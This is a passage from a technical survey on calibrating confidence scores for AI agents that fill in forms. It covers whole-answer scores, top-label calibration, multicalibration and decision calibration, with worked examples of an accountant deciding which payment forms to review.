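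Sharpness also improved somewhat. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with 20% for early steps in general. But the agent mostly got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, except in the first few steps in a second environment, TextWorld. Such a score can help someone decide which tasks to give the agent, but it is less useful for choosing among several answers to the same task.

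### Scoring a document without labels

Goh and Mueller's tool, CONSTRUCT, scores the whole document as well as its fields, and it needs no labelled examples. Three of its five calls produce a rating of the whole document. In one of these, the checking model must first argue that the output might be wrong. The other two also list suspicious fields.

CONSTRUCT turns each set of n field ratings from the remaining two calls, s₁ to sₙ, into a document rating with the harmonic mean,

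n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ),

which stays low if any one field has a very low rating. For the four field scores of the invoice with the impossible date, this formula gives about 0.10, well below their plain average. The final document score is the average of all five document ratings.

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four datasets with outputs from five language models. In every combination, it separated fully correct documents from the rest better than a single rating from a checking model. It also beat average token probabilities wherever those were available. Removing any one of its five calls lowered the AUC by 3.2 to 5.7%, and the most valuable call went through the evidence for every field before rating the whole. Adding more calls improved the result by less than 1%.

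These scores aren't calibrated, so an organisation that wants to approve documents at 0.9 would first have to label some past documents. It could then use the CONSTRUCT score as a feature in Kuleshov and Liang's procedure.

### Objections to a whole-answer score

Critics can point out that the score falls when someone adds trivial parts. Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that a payment form's critical fields are all correct. The company then adds 20 descriptive fields, each with an independent 1% chance of error. The probability that every field is correct falls to about 0.78, so the accountant now reviews forms that are no riskier than before.

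Lonkar's event avoids this because it leaves out fields that aren't critical. If the new fields *are* critical, the score should fall, because the payment can now go wrong in more ways. The objection applies to a careless definition of "all correct", though agreeing on a better one can take some work.

The accountant decides whether to open the form before she decides what to correct, and she needs the whole-answer score for the first decision. She can't tell from a score of 0.18 which field to fix, however the event is defined, but once she opens the form, field scores can show her where to look. CONSTRUCT provides both with little extra computation, since some of the same calls contribute to each.

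The objection that the score treats one wrong field like ten is harder to answer. That treatment is right if any error misdirects the payment. But suppose each wrong field costs $3 to correct later, and two agents each get 90% of their forms entirely right. When the first agent fails, it gets one field wrong, so its errors cost an average of $0.30 per form. When the second fails, it gets all ten wrong, so its errors cost an average of $3 per form. Both agents should have a whole-answer score of 0.9, but if a review costs $1, the accountant should approve the first agent's forms without checking them and review the second's.

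## Top-label calibration: conditioning the score on what the agent answered

A calibrated whole-answer score can still mislead the accountant about the form in front of her, because calibration only requires the score to match the agent's average accuracy over all answers with that score. Suppose an agent recommends either paying or disputing an invoice, and gives both recommendations 0.9. If it is almost always right about paying but often wrong about disputing, 0.9 can be correct on average but much too high for disputes. Top-label calibration rules this out by requiring the score to match the agent's accuracy for each recommendation separately.

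Gupta and Ramdas express the difference as one extra condition. Let X be a case, c(X) the agent's answer, h(X) the score and Y the correct answer. The scores have *confidence calibration* if

P(Y = c(X) | h(X) = p) = p, for every p in use.

They have *top-label calibration* if

P(Y = c(X) | h(X) = p, c(X) = a) = p, for every answer a and every p in use.

The argument for also conditioning on the answer is that people always see the score with it. A patient who hears "disease D, 0.6" wants to know what share of patients told the same thing had disease D. Under confidence calibration, 0.6 is only the share of patients given that score who had whichever disease the system named for them.

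In Gupta and Ramdas's example, the system makes two predictions equally often:

| Prediction | Share of cases | Score | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 20% |
| Disease 2 | 50% | 0.6 | 100% |

60% of the predictions are right, so the confidence calibration error is zero. But the score is 40 points too high for disease 1 and 40 points too low for disease 2, which gives a top-label error of 0.4. These errors cancel in the confidence calibration error, just as the errors for amounts and currencies did when the part scores were pooled. Because of this cancelling, the top-label error is never smaller than the confidence calibration error.

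Suppose these were an agent's answers, and a review costs 5 while a wrong approval costs 10. Reviewing is then worthwhile only for answers scored below 0.5. If all 1,000 answers are scored 0.6, the approver approves them all and loses 4,000 on the 400 that are wrong. If half are scored 0.2 and half are scored 1, the approver reviews the 500 doubtful answers for 2,500 and loses nothing on the rest.

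The approver who saw only 0.6 still predicted the 4,000 correctly. A theorem about decision calibration shows that a confidence-calibrated score predicts average losses correctly when the only choice is to accept an answer or abstain at a fixed loss. But the approver could not tell from the score alone that another policy would have had lower losses.

### Image classifiers and yes-or-no problems

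Gupta and Ramdas compared the two errors on older image classifiers. One of these was ResNet-50, which they tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Among the pictures that ResNet-50 scored between 0.5 and 0.6, the average score was 0.545 and the accuracy was almost the same. But within that group, the network was right only about 20% of the time when it chose one class and about 90% of the time when it chose another.

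Across four networks, the top-label error was often two to three times the confidence calibration error. Both were small. For example, ResNet-50's top-label error was 0.025. About 92% of its scores were above 0.9, so few pictures fell in the badly mixed range between 0.5 and 0.6.

Gupta and Ramdas correct the scores by splitting the task into one yes-or-no problem for each class. For the class "cat", a developer collects the labelled pictures that the network classified as cats and marks each classification right or wrong. Any method for calibrating yes-or-no predictions can then adjust the scores for "cat". The developer repeats this for every class, and the system uses the adjustment that matches its answer. The answers don't change, so accuracy stays the same.

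They used histogram binning, which groups cases with similar scores into bins of equal size and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average top-label error fell only from 0.025 to 0.020, but the largest gap for any class and bin fell from 0.315 to 0.107.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same method raised ResNet-50's average error from 0.118 to 0.143. Gupta and Ramdas suspect this happened because the network chose some classes too rarely. They had 5,000 pictures for calibration, or about 50 per class, and the method divided each class's pictures among 15 bins, so a typical bin had about three.

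### Which answer is the "top" one?

The top label for a picture is the most likely class, but an answer with several parts can have two candidates for the top label. Suppose a payment form has two boxes, one for a foreign supplier and one for a tax exemption that only foreign suppliers can claim. The agent assigns probabilities of 0.4 to (0,0), 0.3 to (1,0) and 0.3 to (1,1), where 1 means a ticked box.

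The most likely whole answer is (0,0). But the supplier is foreign with probability 0.6 and exempt with probability 0.3, so choosing the more likely value for each box separately gives (1,0).

| Answer | Chance that both boxes are right | Expected number of wrong boxes |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| (1,0) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| (1,1) | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Each candidate is best for a different loss. If any mistake spoils the form, the agent should return (0,0), the answer most likely to be entirely right. If each wrong box does the same harm and the harms add up, it should return (1,0), which minimises the expected *Hamming loss*, the share of parts that are wrong. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, show that in general the most likely whole answer minimises expected all-or-nothing loss, while combining the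 most likely value of each part minimises expected Hamming loss. These two answers can differ in every part. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, give a three-part example where the best answer is (0,0,0) under one loss and (1,1,1) under the other.

An answer chosen to minimize one loss can do much worse on another. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that picking the likeliest value of each part, rather than the likeliest whole answer, can raise the chance of an imperfect answer by almost 50 percentage points. Picking the likeliest whole answer instead can raise the expected share of wrong parts by almost (m − 2)/(m + 2), where m > 3 is the number of parts. For a ten-field form, that is almost two thirds of the fields.

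These are worst cases, and the two choices often agree. They agree if the parts are independent given the input, or if one whole answer has a probability of at least 0.5, because each of its parts must then be at least that likely. An accountant who approves only forms with at least a 0.9 chance of being entirely right will therefore never approve a form on which the two choices differ. With an additive loss, she might reasonably approve a form that probably contains a small mistake, and the two choices may differ on such a form.

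An agent might return one of these candidates without deliberately choosing it. If it fills in the boxes in order and takes the likelier value each time, it ticks the first box and can no longer return (0,0). Despite its name, top-label calibration applies to whatever answer the agent returns, so a whole-answer score for (1,0) should be 0.3, even though another answer has a probability of 0.4.

### Grouping answers that never recur

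With two boxes, there are only four possible answers, so a developer could collect enough examples of each. But a real form with 200 payees, any amount up to $10,000 and any date in a year has about 73 billion possible combinations. If the same payee, amount, date and account number appear twice, they are more likely to indicate a duplicate payment than to provide useful calibration data. When each answer occurs only once, its observed accuracy is always 0 or 1, and a developer can't use that to learn a score for the next form.

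The usual substitute is to require calibration among *similar* answers. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, sort pairs of questions and answers into groups and require

P(the answer is right | score = p, group = s) = p, for every group s and every p in use.

Confidence calibration puts all pairs in one group, while top-label calibration puts each distinct answer in its own group. The developer can choose any grouping in between.

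Manggala and colleagues form the groups automatically. A small language model turns each question-and-answer pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program repeatedly splits the pairs into groups with similar numbers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the confidence that the Mistral model stated under one of the prompts had an average calibration error within groups of 0.532. Ordinary histogram binning reduced this to 0.392, and a method that fitted each group separately but borrowed information from the others reduced it to 0.16. The groups have no names, though, so an accountant might not know which answers hers is being compared with.

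*Multicalibration* allows the groups to overlap, which suits forms better because one payment can be foreign, go to a new payee and have more than ten fields. Ten such yes-or-no properties would need 1,024 separate groups to cover every combination, while multicalibration can use ten groups, or 20 if it also covers the payments without each property. With these groups, the guarantee covers foreign payments and payments to new payees, but not necessarily foreign payments to new payees.

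Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) apply this to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They point out that a model may reliably name the capitals of US states and still invent citations for theorems. They form groups by clustering the prompts or by having a language model answer questions about them, such as whether a prompt concerns mathematics. The system must be able to identify the group when it gives the score, so a group could be "payments over $5,000" but not "payments that the supplier later disputed".

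The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and score level that contributes most to the calibration error, weighted by how common that combination is. If the agent gives 0.8 to many foreign payments and only 60% of those answers are right, the algorithm changes those scores to 0.6. It repeats this until the remaining errors are small enough. Since the groups overlap, correcting one can disturb another, but each correction lowers the squared error on the calibration data, so the process must end. The guarantee is looser for rarer groups. A group with 1% of the answers may have 50 times the squared calibration error of a group with half of them.

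Detommaso and colleagues tested several methods on 16 topics from MMLU, using four language models. Averaging their results equally over the topics gives these squared calibration errors:

| Method | Uses groups? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | No | 0.091 |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 0.041 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.032 |
| A single rescaling curve | No | 0.027 |
| Multicalibration with safeguards | Yes | 0.023 |

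Most of the improvement came from calibrating at all. The basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than both methods that don't use groups, because it can make corrections based on very few cases. The improved version corrects wider ranges of scores at once and stops when a group is too small or when results on held-out data no longer improve. This version beat the single curve on every topic, but usually only slightly. A squared error of 0.023 still means a typical gap of about 15 percentage points.

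### Choosing useful groups

Grouping questions by topic can also hide differences between answers. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at computer security questions after calibrating the scores by topic. Among answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were right. When the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the others. The comparison used fewer than 100 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

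Across four benchmarks, adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the squared error by 4.5 to 15.0% compared with topics alone. On three of the four, the reasoning groups worked better even without the topics. Fedorova and colleagues therefore distinguish groups that need a guarantee for outside reasons, such as medical questions, from groups included only because they reveal errors. They prove that, under this kind of algorithm, extra groups can improve accuracy only if they provide information about errors that the existing groups miss.

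The type of action is a natural choice for the first kind of group. A company may want a separate guarantee for sending money, even if the agent makes errors just as often when drafting emails. The number of parts in an answer suits the second kind, because it affects how often the whole answer is right. Suppose half of the forms have three fields, half have 30, and the agent gets each field right with an independent probability of 98%. About 94% of the short forms and 55% of the long ones will be entirely right.

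A constant score of 0.74 would be calibrated over all these forms. If each review counts as a loss of 1 and each wrong approval as a loss of 10, an accountant using that score would review all 1,000 forms, for a total loss of 1,000. With scores of 0.94 for short forms and 0.55 for long ones, she would approve the short forms and review only the long ones, for an expected total loss of about 794.

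Research on code has started to group answers in similar ways. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) group them by problem complexity, code length and programming language. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that calibration error was roughly three to four times as high for code that had to fit into a whole project as for single functions.

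Code that failed to build accounted for 45 to 82% of that increase, so size alone doesn't explain it. The study counted such code as insecure whatever the model's confidence. Among code that did build, the error was still 4 to 27 percentage points higher than for single functions. An approver can run a build before looking at the score, so "builds successfully" could also be a useful group.

Another possibility is to group by user. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* analyses over 24 million interactions with coding tools. A single calibration curve for all users did not consistently make the scores more useful, but personal calibration could help when there was enough data about a user. The study calibrated scores against whether the developer accepted the suggested code, which can differ from whether the code was right.

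Each additional group needs labelled examples, so a developer can't simply add every property that might matter.

### Questions with several correct answers

The formulas for confidence and top-label calibration compare the agent's answer with a single correct answer, Y, but many tasks have more than one. An expense might fit either of two budget codes, or an agent might be able to complete a task in several ways. The score should then be the probability that the agent's answer is acceptable, but a common way of estimating confidence measures something else.

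That method asks a model the same question many times and uses the share of responses that agree with the chosen answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with headache drugs. A model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 responses, so that answer gets a score of 0.9. When asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it names acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. Again, 18 of the 20 responses are right, but acetaminophen gets only 0.3.

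Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,000 questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. They kept the wording and subject matter similar, for example by asking for one winner of an award and varying the range of years. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Number of correct answers | Accuracy | Agreement-based confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
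| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

The questions got easier as the number of correct answers rose, but the model's confidence fell by 15.4 points. It went from being about 3 points overconfident to about 26 points underconfident. The confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell by only 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model knowing more of the correct answers and so varying its responses more.

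Answers with many parts could make the problem worse. Suppose a form has five fields, each with two equally acceptable values, and the agent picks between them at random. Every completed form is correct, but two attempts at the same form will match completely only one time in 32, on average.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities that the model assigned to its sampled responses, instead of counting only the responses that agree. On questions with mixed numbers of correct answers, this gave an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement. On questions with one correct answer, the two methods were almost equal.

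The sum gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it is closer to a score for the question than for a particular answer. If a model assigns a high probability to both a right answer and a wrong one, the sum will be high whichever it returns.

Another remedy is to calibrate separately for questions that probably have more than one correct answer. A system usually won't know how many a question has, but a language model could judge whether there is likely to be more than one. Separate calibration would raise these questions' scores, by about 26 points on average in Wang and colleagues' six-answer group.

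## Decision calibration: letting the approver's losses choose the event

Calibrating scores separately for different groups of answers makes them more accurate, but the accountant still has to know what a score should measure. A whole-answer score, for example, counts an answer with one mistake the same as an answer with ten, even if ten would cost her much more. She can use what mistakes cost her to choose the event that the score should measure.

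### From the loss to the event

Before approving a form, the accountant needs to know how much she would lose, on average, by approving forms like it. Let Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) be the form's correctness vector and ℓ(Z) the loss from approving it. If a review costs c, she should approve when

E[ℓ(Z)] ≤ c.

The approver's loss determines what she needs to know about Z. Suppose she loses L if there are any mistakes, however many. The product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ is 1 if every part is right and 0 otherwise, so her loss is L(1 − Z₁Z₂…Zₙ). Her expected loss is L times the probability of at least one mistake, so the event is "every part is right". If only one field matters to her, the event is "this field is right". If she can tolerate one mistake but not two, the event is "at most one part is wrong".

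With an additive loss, the approver's expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities that each part is wrong. She can express this sum using the probability of a single event by picking one part at random, with each part's chance proportional to the loss it would cause if wrong. If the losses from all the parts add up to M, her expected loss is M times the probability that the chosen part is wrong.

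The same method works for any loss with a maximum M. The agent's score should be

1 − E[ℓ(Z)] / M,

and the accountant should approve when the score is at least 1 − c/M. This is the earlier approval rule with M in place of L. For an all-or-nothing loss, the score is simply the probability that every part is right. For other losses, it can give partial credit for an answer with a few mistakes.

The table applies this to the three agents that each get 95% of the fields right on ten-field forms. It shows the average loss from approving a form without checking it. A review carries a loss of 1, so the accountant should approve without checking when the average loss is at most 1.

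| Loss | Event | Never two errors on one form | Independent errors | Errors always all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if any field is wrong | Every field is right | 5, review | about 4, review | 0.5, approve |
| 1 for each wrong field | A randomly chosen field is right | 0.5, approve | 0.5, approve | 0.5, approve |
| 100 if the account number is wrong | The account number is right | 5, review | 5, review | 5, review |
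| 10 if two or more fields are wrong | At most one field is wrong | 0, approve | about 0.86, approve | 0.5, approve |

The agent that never makes two mistakes on one form causes the largest average loss when a form with any mistake carries a loss of 10, but causes no loss when the accountant can tolerate one mistake per form. The agent with independent errors makes two or more mistakes on about 8.6% of its forms. If the loss on each of those forms were 15 instead of 10, its average loss would rise to about 1.29, and the accountant should review its forms but still approve those from the other two agents.

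Real losses may lie between these cases. Hüllermeier and colleagues consider the all-or-nothing and Hamming losses rather extreme and propose a family of losses in between. Some losses depend on pairs of parts. Suppose a bank rejects any payment whose payee doesn't match the account number, so money goes to the wrong recipient only if both fields are wrong. The accountant then needs the probability that both are wrong, which she can't calculate from the two separate scores unless the errors are independent. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* gives an established performance measure for which choosing the best answer also generally requires probabilities for pairs of labels, but not for every possible combination.

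Systems that decide which answers to automate often start from a target accuracy instead. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, train a scorer on answers marked right or wrong, then choose a threshold so that the automated answers reach a target accuracy. This works well if all wrong answers are about equally harmful. With a 95% target on payment forms, the accountant wouldn't know whether the other 5% had a bad memo line or a bad account number.

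*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, instead sets the threshold from estimated costs. The cost of a review is the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate, and the cost of a missed error is estimated from the revenue the business expects to lose when customers leave. The method still uses one cost for every missed error, but an organisation can use it to estimate c and L from figures it may already have.

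Another option is to tell the agent the losses and let it decide when to ask for help. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), stating the losses affected language models' decisions only when the models reasoned at length before answering (extended thinking).

### What the approver can rely on

Choosing the right event doesn't make the forecast accurate. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) ask what conditions a forecast must meet before people with particular losses can rely on it. In their example, a company sells hospitals a model that predicts skin diseases from photographs. The hospitals offer different treatments and have different losses, which the company doesn't know.

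For each case X, the model gives a forecast p̂(X), which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. For a payment form, the outcomes could be the possible correctness vectors. A decision rule δ turns the forecast into an action, such as "treat" or "approve". The forecast is *decision calibrated* for a set of losses and a set of rules if, for every loss ℓ and every rule δ with the same available actions,

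E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))].

Here Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast. The left side is the average loss someone would calculate by assuming the forecasts are correct, and the right side is the actual average loss.

Zhao and colleagues mostly consider people who choose the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, called the *best response*. If the set of rules contains the best-response rule for every loss in the set of losses, decision calibration gives each person two guarantees.

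The first is that people can accurately estimate their average loss before they know any outcomes. This helps a hospital that can't follow up all its patients, or an accountant who won't hear about a misdirected payment for months.

The other guarantee, *no regret*, is that a person can't do better by switching to a rule that would be best for another loss in the set. According to the forecast, the person's own rule does at least as well as the alternative. Because the forecast gives the correct average loss for both rules, the same is true in reality. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the corresponding guarantees for ordinary calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets". Researchers also use this regret to measure calibration error, as in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026).

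For a single yes-or-no event, ordinary calibration is enough for everyone. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 0.9, so it is best to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, anyone who relies only on it can do no better than to apply this rule to the forecast probability, even if a better forecaster could give more precise probabilities.

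Two accountants who approve at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 can use the same calibrated probability that every field is right. Decision calibration becomes useful when there are more than two possible outcomes and people care about different aspects of them.

### Which approvers each kind of calibration serves

Zhao and colleagues prove that three older kinds of calibration are equivalent to decision calibration for three different sets of losses.

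| Kind of calibration | People it serves |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Those who either accept the likeliest answer or abstain at a fixed loss |
| Classwise calibration | Those who say yes, say no or abstain about one outcome at a time, with their own penalties for false alarms and misses |
| Distribution calibration | Everyone, whatever their losses and however many actions they have |

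Classwise calibration requires that each outcome happen in a fraction p of the cases where the forecast gives it probability p. Distribution calibration is much stronger. It requires that, among all the cases that receive the same complete forecast q, the outcomes occur with exactly the frequencies in q.

A complete forecast for a ten-field form has 1,024 probabilities, one for each correctness vector. Few forms are likely to receive exactly the same forecast, so distribution calibration is very hard to check. Zhao and colleagues therefore aim for decision calibration across all losses with a limited number of actions, K. The accountant has only two actions, approve and review.

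For someone with a known loss and K actions, decision calibration is as good as distribution calibration. Zhao and colleagues show this by replacing all the forecasts that lead the person to the same action with their average. This leaves at most K different forecasts, which satisfy distribution calibration and lead the person to the same action as before in every case.

The earlier example may seem to conflict with the result for confidence calibration. In that example, two answers both scored 0.6, although one was right far less often. The scores satisfied confidence calibration, yet the approver lost 4,000 when she could have lost 2,500.

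This is consistent with the no-regret guarantee, which compares only certain rules. For someone who can accept the most likely answer or abstain, those rules all have the form "accept if the top probability is above t". Both answers had a top probability of 0.6, so every such rule treats them alike. The best of them approves everything and loses 4,000, while reviewing everything loses 5,000. To lose only 2,500, a rule would have to review one answer and approve the other at the same score, and the guarantee doesn't cover such rules.

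If the approver may set a separate threshold for each answer, she needs top-label calibration. She might want separate thresholds if a mistaken payment cost more than a mistaken dispute. For example, she could approve only payments with scores above t. She can predict her losses under that rule correctly for every t only if the score matches the agent's accuracy on payments at every score level. The same goes for disputes.

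Even under distribution calibration, the best response to the forecast is guaranteed to be optimal only among policies that use no information about the case beyond the forecast (*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026). An accountant who also looks at the invoice may be able to do better.

### Correcting the forecasts

Zhao and colleagues achieve decision calibration by correcting existing forecasts in rounds. Any loss with K actions divides the forecasts into K groups, one for each action. In each round, the algorithm searches for the division with the largest total gap between the average forecast and the actual outcomes in its groups. It then shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's average error.

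Suppose a rule leaves 1,000 patients untreated. The forecasts give them a 2% chance of melanoma on average, but 50 of them (5%) have it. The algorithm raises the melanoma forecast for each of these patients by three percentage points and adjusts their forecasts for the other diseases in the same way. Some patients' forecast risk may now be high enough for treatment, which changes the groups, so the algorithm searches again.

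The number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε², where ε is the remaining error the developer will tolerate. Searching over every possible division is slow, so in practice the algorithm uses soft boundaries between groups, which it can adjust gradually. With enough data, the corrections don't noticeably increase the forecast's squared error.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images in seven categories, using an image classifier with about 90% accuracy. They first considered a hospital deciding whether to treat a patient. Before the correction, the hospital's real loss was generally much greater than the loss it would have calculated from the forecasts. Afterwards, the two almost matched.

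They then generated 500 random loss functions, each with three actions. About five rounds of correction reduced the average and largest gaps between predicted and real losses. The method did better than Dirichlet calibration, an existing technique for adjusting all the probabilities together. But the real losses fell only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4%. So the hospitals would have gained mainly from better estimates of their losses, and much less from better decisions.

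The second test used ImageNet, a collection of pictures in up to 1,000 categories, with 40,000 labelled pictures for the correction and 10,000 for testing. With all 1,000 categories, the method still reduced the gap, but by less, and it was more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the calibration data. Dirichlet calibration worked reasonably well with ten categories but very badly with 1,000. These experiments used older image classifiers and mostly random losses, so they show that the method can work but provide little evidence about its value for agents that fill in forms.

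Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration doesn't guarantee sharpness, since a constant forecast can pass. Alves and Vermeersch found a nearly constant forecast in a small language model. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.07, but it took just eight different values over 10,705 answers. With a threshold of 0.5, 82% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 80% of all its answers. Their trained scorer had a larger calibration error, 0.22, but 95% of the answers it accepted at the same threshold were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right answers.

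### Losses that don't add up across the parts

A ten-field form has 1,024 possible correctness vectors, and a probability for each is enough to calculate the expected value of any loss on the form as a weighted sum. Forecasting ten numbers, one for each field, is much simpler, but these are enough only if the loss is *linear* in the parts, meaning that it is a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of the Zᵢ. The expected loss then depends only on how often each part is right.

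All-or-nothing loss isn't linear. Suppose two agents fill in forms with two fields, and the loss is 10 if a form contains any mistake. Agent A gets both fields right on half its forms and both wrong on the other half. Agent B gets exactly one field wrong on every form, and each field is wrong half the time. Each field is right on half the forms for both agents, so any linear loss would have the same average for both. But the all-or-nothing loss averages 5 per form for agent A and 10 for agent B.

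The solution is to also forecast the product Z₁Z₂. The loss, 10 − 10Z₁Z₂, is linear in that product. The average of the product is the probability that both fields are right, so the extra forecast is the whole-answer confidence.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*. They add quantities calculated from the outcome until every loss they want to cover is at least approximately a weighted sum of those quantities. This is useful for risk-averse people, such as investors for whom one very large loss is worse than several small ones with the same total.

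To cover every possible loss on a ten-field form, the list of quantities must include 1,023 products, one for each field, each pair of fields, and so on up to all ten. With 50 fields, there are more than a quadrillion. Tang and colleagues prove that if people always choose the action with the lowest forecast loss, the number of labelled cases needed to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length.

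They get around this by assuming that people switch between actions gradually. If f is the forecast loss from approving and c is the cost of a review, the accountant approves with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(f − c))).

β controls how sharply she switches. With c = 1 and β = 5, she approves 92% of forms with a forecast loss of 0.5, 62% of those at 0.9, and almost none at 4. Economists use this formula, the *quantal response* model, to describe people who don't always pick the best option. If she behaves this way, the amount of data needed no longer depends on the length of the list, but the no-regret guarantee weakens by up to about 0.34 per form in this example.

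A real accountant probably wouldn't want to approve payments partly at random. If she knows her loss, she can avoid the problem by asking for a forecast of the loss itself, which is a single number however many fields the form has. Tang and colleagues' system has a similar interface. People give it their loss function and a possible action, and it returns the estimated loss instead of the long list of forecasts. The paper's result matters most to a provider that wants to serve many approvers without knowing their losses in advance.

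### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

Forecasts often pass some calibration tests but not others. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cautious person should act on such forecasts. The person considers every way the real frequencies could differ from the forecasts that is consistent with the tests the forecasts are known to pass. They then find each policy's worst average result across these possibilities and choose the policy for which that result is best.

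If the forecasts have passed no tests, the best cautious policy is to ignore them and take the action that is safest in the worst case. If they are fully calibrated, the best policy is to trust them completely. Kiyani and colleagues prove that choosing the best response to the forecasts, as if they were fully calibrated, is already the best cautious policy once the forecasts pass one test for each action, so trust need not grow gradually with each extra test. Among the cases where that action is the best response to the forecast, the average forecast must equal the average outcome. This condition is a slightly stronger version of Zhao and colleagues' definition.

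The accountant therefore needs only two tests. Suppose any mistake costs 10, a review costs 1, and the agent forecasts the loss from approving each of 1,000 forms:

| Forms | Forecast loss per form | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | Approve |
| 300 | 0.8 | Approve |
| 400 | 3 | Review |

The total forecast loss for the 600 forms to approve is 120 + 240 = 360, so exactly 36 of them should contain a mistake. The forecast loss for the other 400 is 1,200, so 120 of those should contain a mistake. If both numbers are right, the forecasts pass. The accountant then loses 360 on the forms she approves and 400 on reviews. Her total loss is 760, compared with 1,000 if she reviewed everything and 1,560 if she approved everything.

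The tests don't show how the 36 bad forms divide between the two groups that she approves. If all 36 are among the forms with a forecast loss of 0.8, she would save 60 by reviewing that group, since the reviews would cost 300 and prevent a loss of 360. But if all 36 are in the other group, those reviews would find nothing, and she would lose 660 on the 600 forms. If she approves both groups, she loses exactly 360 however the bad forms are divided.

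The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the forecasts pass the test for every action, following them gives the result they predict in every situation the tests allow. In one of those situations, the forecasts are exactly right, and no other policy based on them can do better. So no other policy based on them can have a better worst case. Passing further tests doesn't change this conclusion.

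Kiyani and colleagues also assume that the loss is linear in whatever the model forecasts. This holds for the accountant if the model forecasts either her loss directly or the probability of the right event.

If nobody has run these tests, the best cautious policy depends on which other tests the forecasts pass. Many developers correct scores in bins, so that the average score in each bin matches the share of correct answers there. The cautious policy is then to act on the bin's average and ignore differences within the bin. Suppose a form scores 0.93, but its bin runs from 0.85 to 0.95 and averages 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, a cautious accountant should review the form, because nothing guarantees that forms at 0.93 are safer than the others in that bin.

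Kiyani and colleagues tested cautious policies on two prediction tasks: choosing staffing levels for a bike-sharing service and choosing how much to invest in housing. The forecasts came from small neural networks trained to minimize squared error, which makes the forecasts approximately pass one simple calibration test without extra correction.

| Task | Conditions | Best response | Cautious policy |
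|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bike sharing | Worst case for best response | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing | Worst case for best response | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The numbers are average payoffs, so higher is better. Caution reduced the payoff by about 2 to 4% under ordinary conditions and raised it by about 5 to 7% in the worst case. Kiyani and colleagues constructed the worst cases mathematically, so the experiment doesn't show how often conditions that bad occur. An accountant who can influence how the agent's scores are calibrated would do better to ask for scores that pass the two tests for her own decision.

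### Averages and other people's losses

These guarantees apply to averages over many cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use decision calibration to promise an individual patient a low expected loss. Similarly, all 36 bad forms the accountant approves could involve the same supplier, even though her total loss is exactly what the agent predicted. She could ask for the tests to hold separately for each supplier, as in multicalibration. Zhao and colleagues expect such guarantees to be much harder to achieve when the losses depend directly on complicated inputs, such as medical images.

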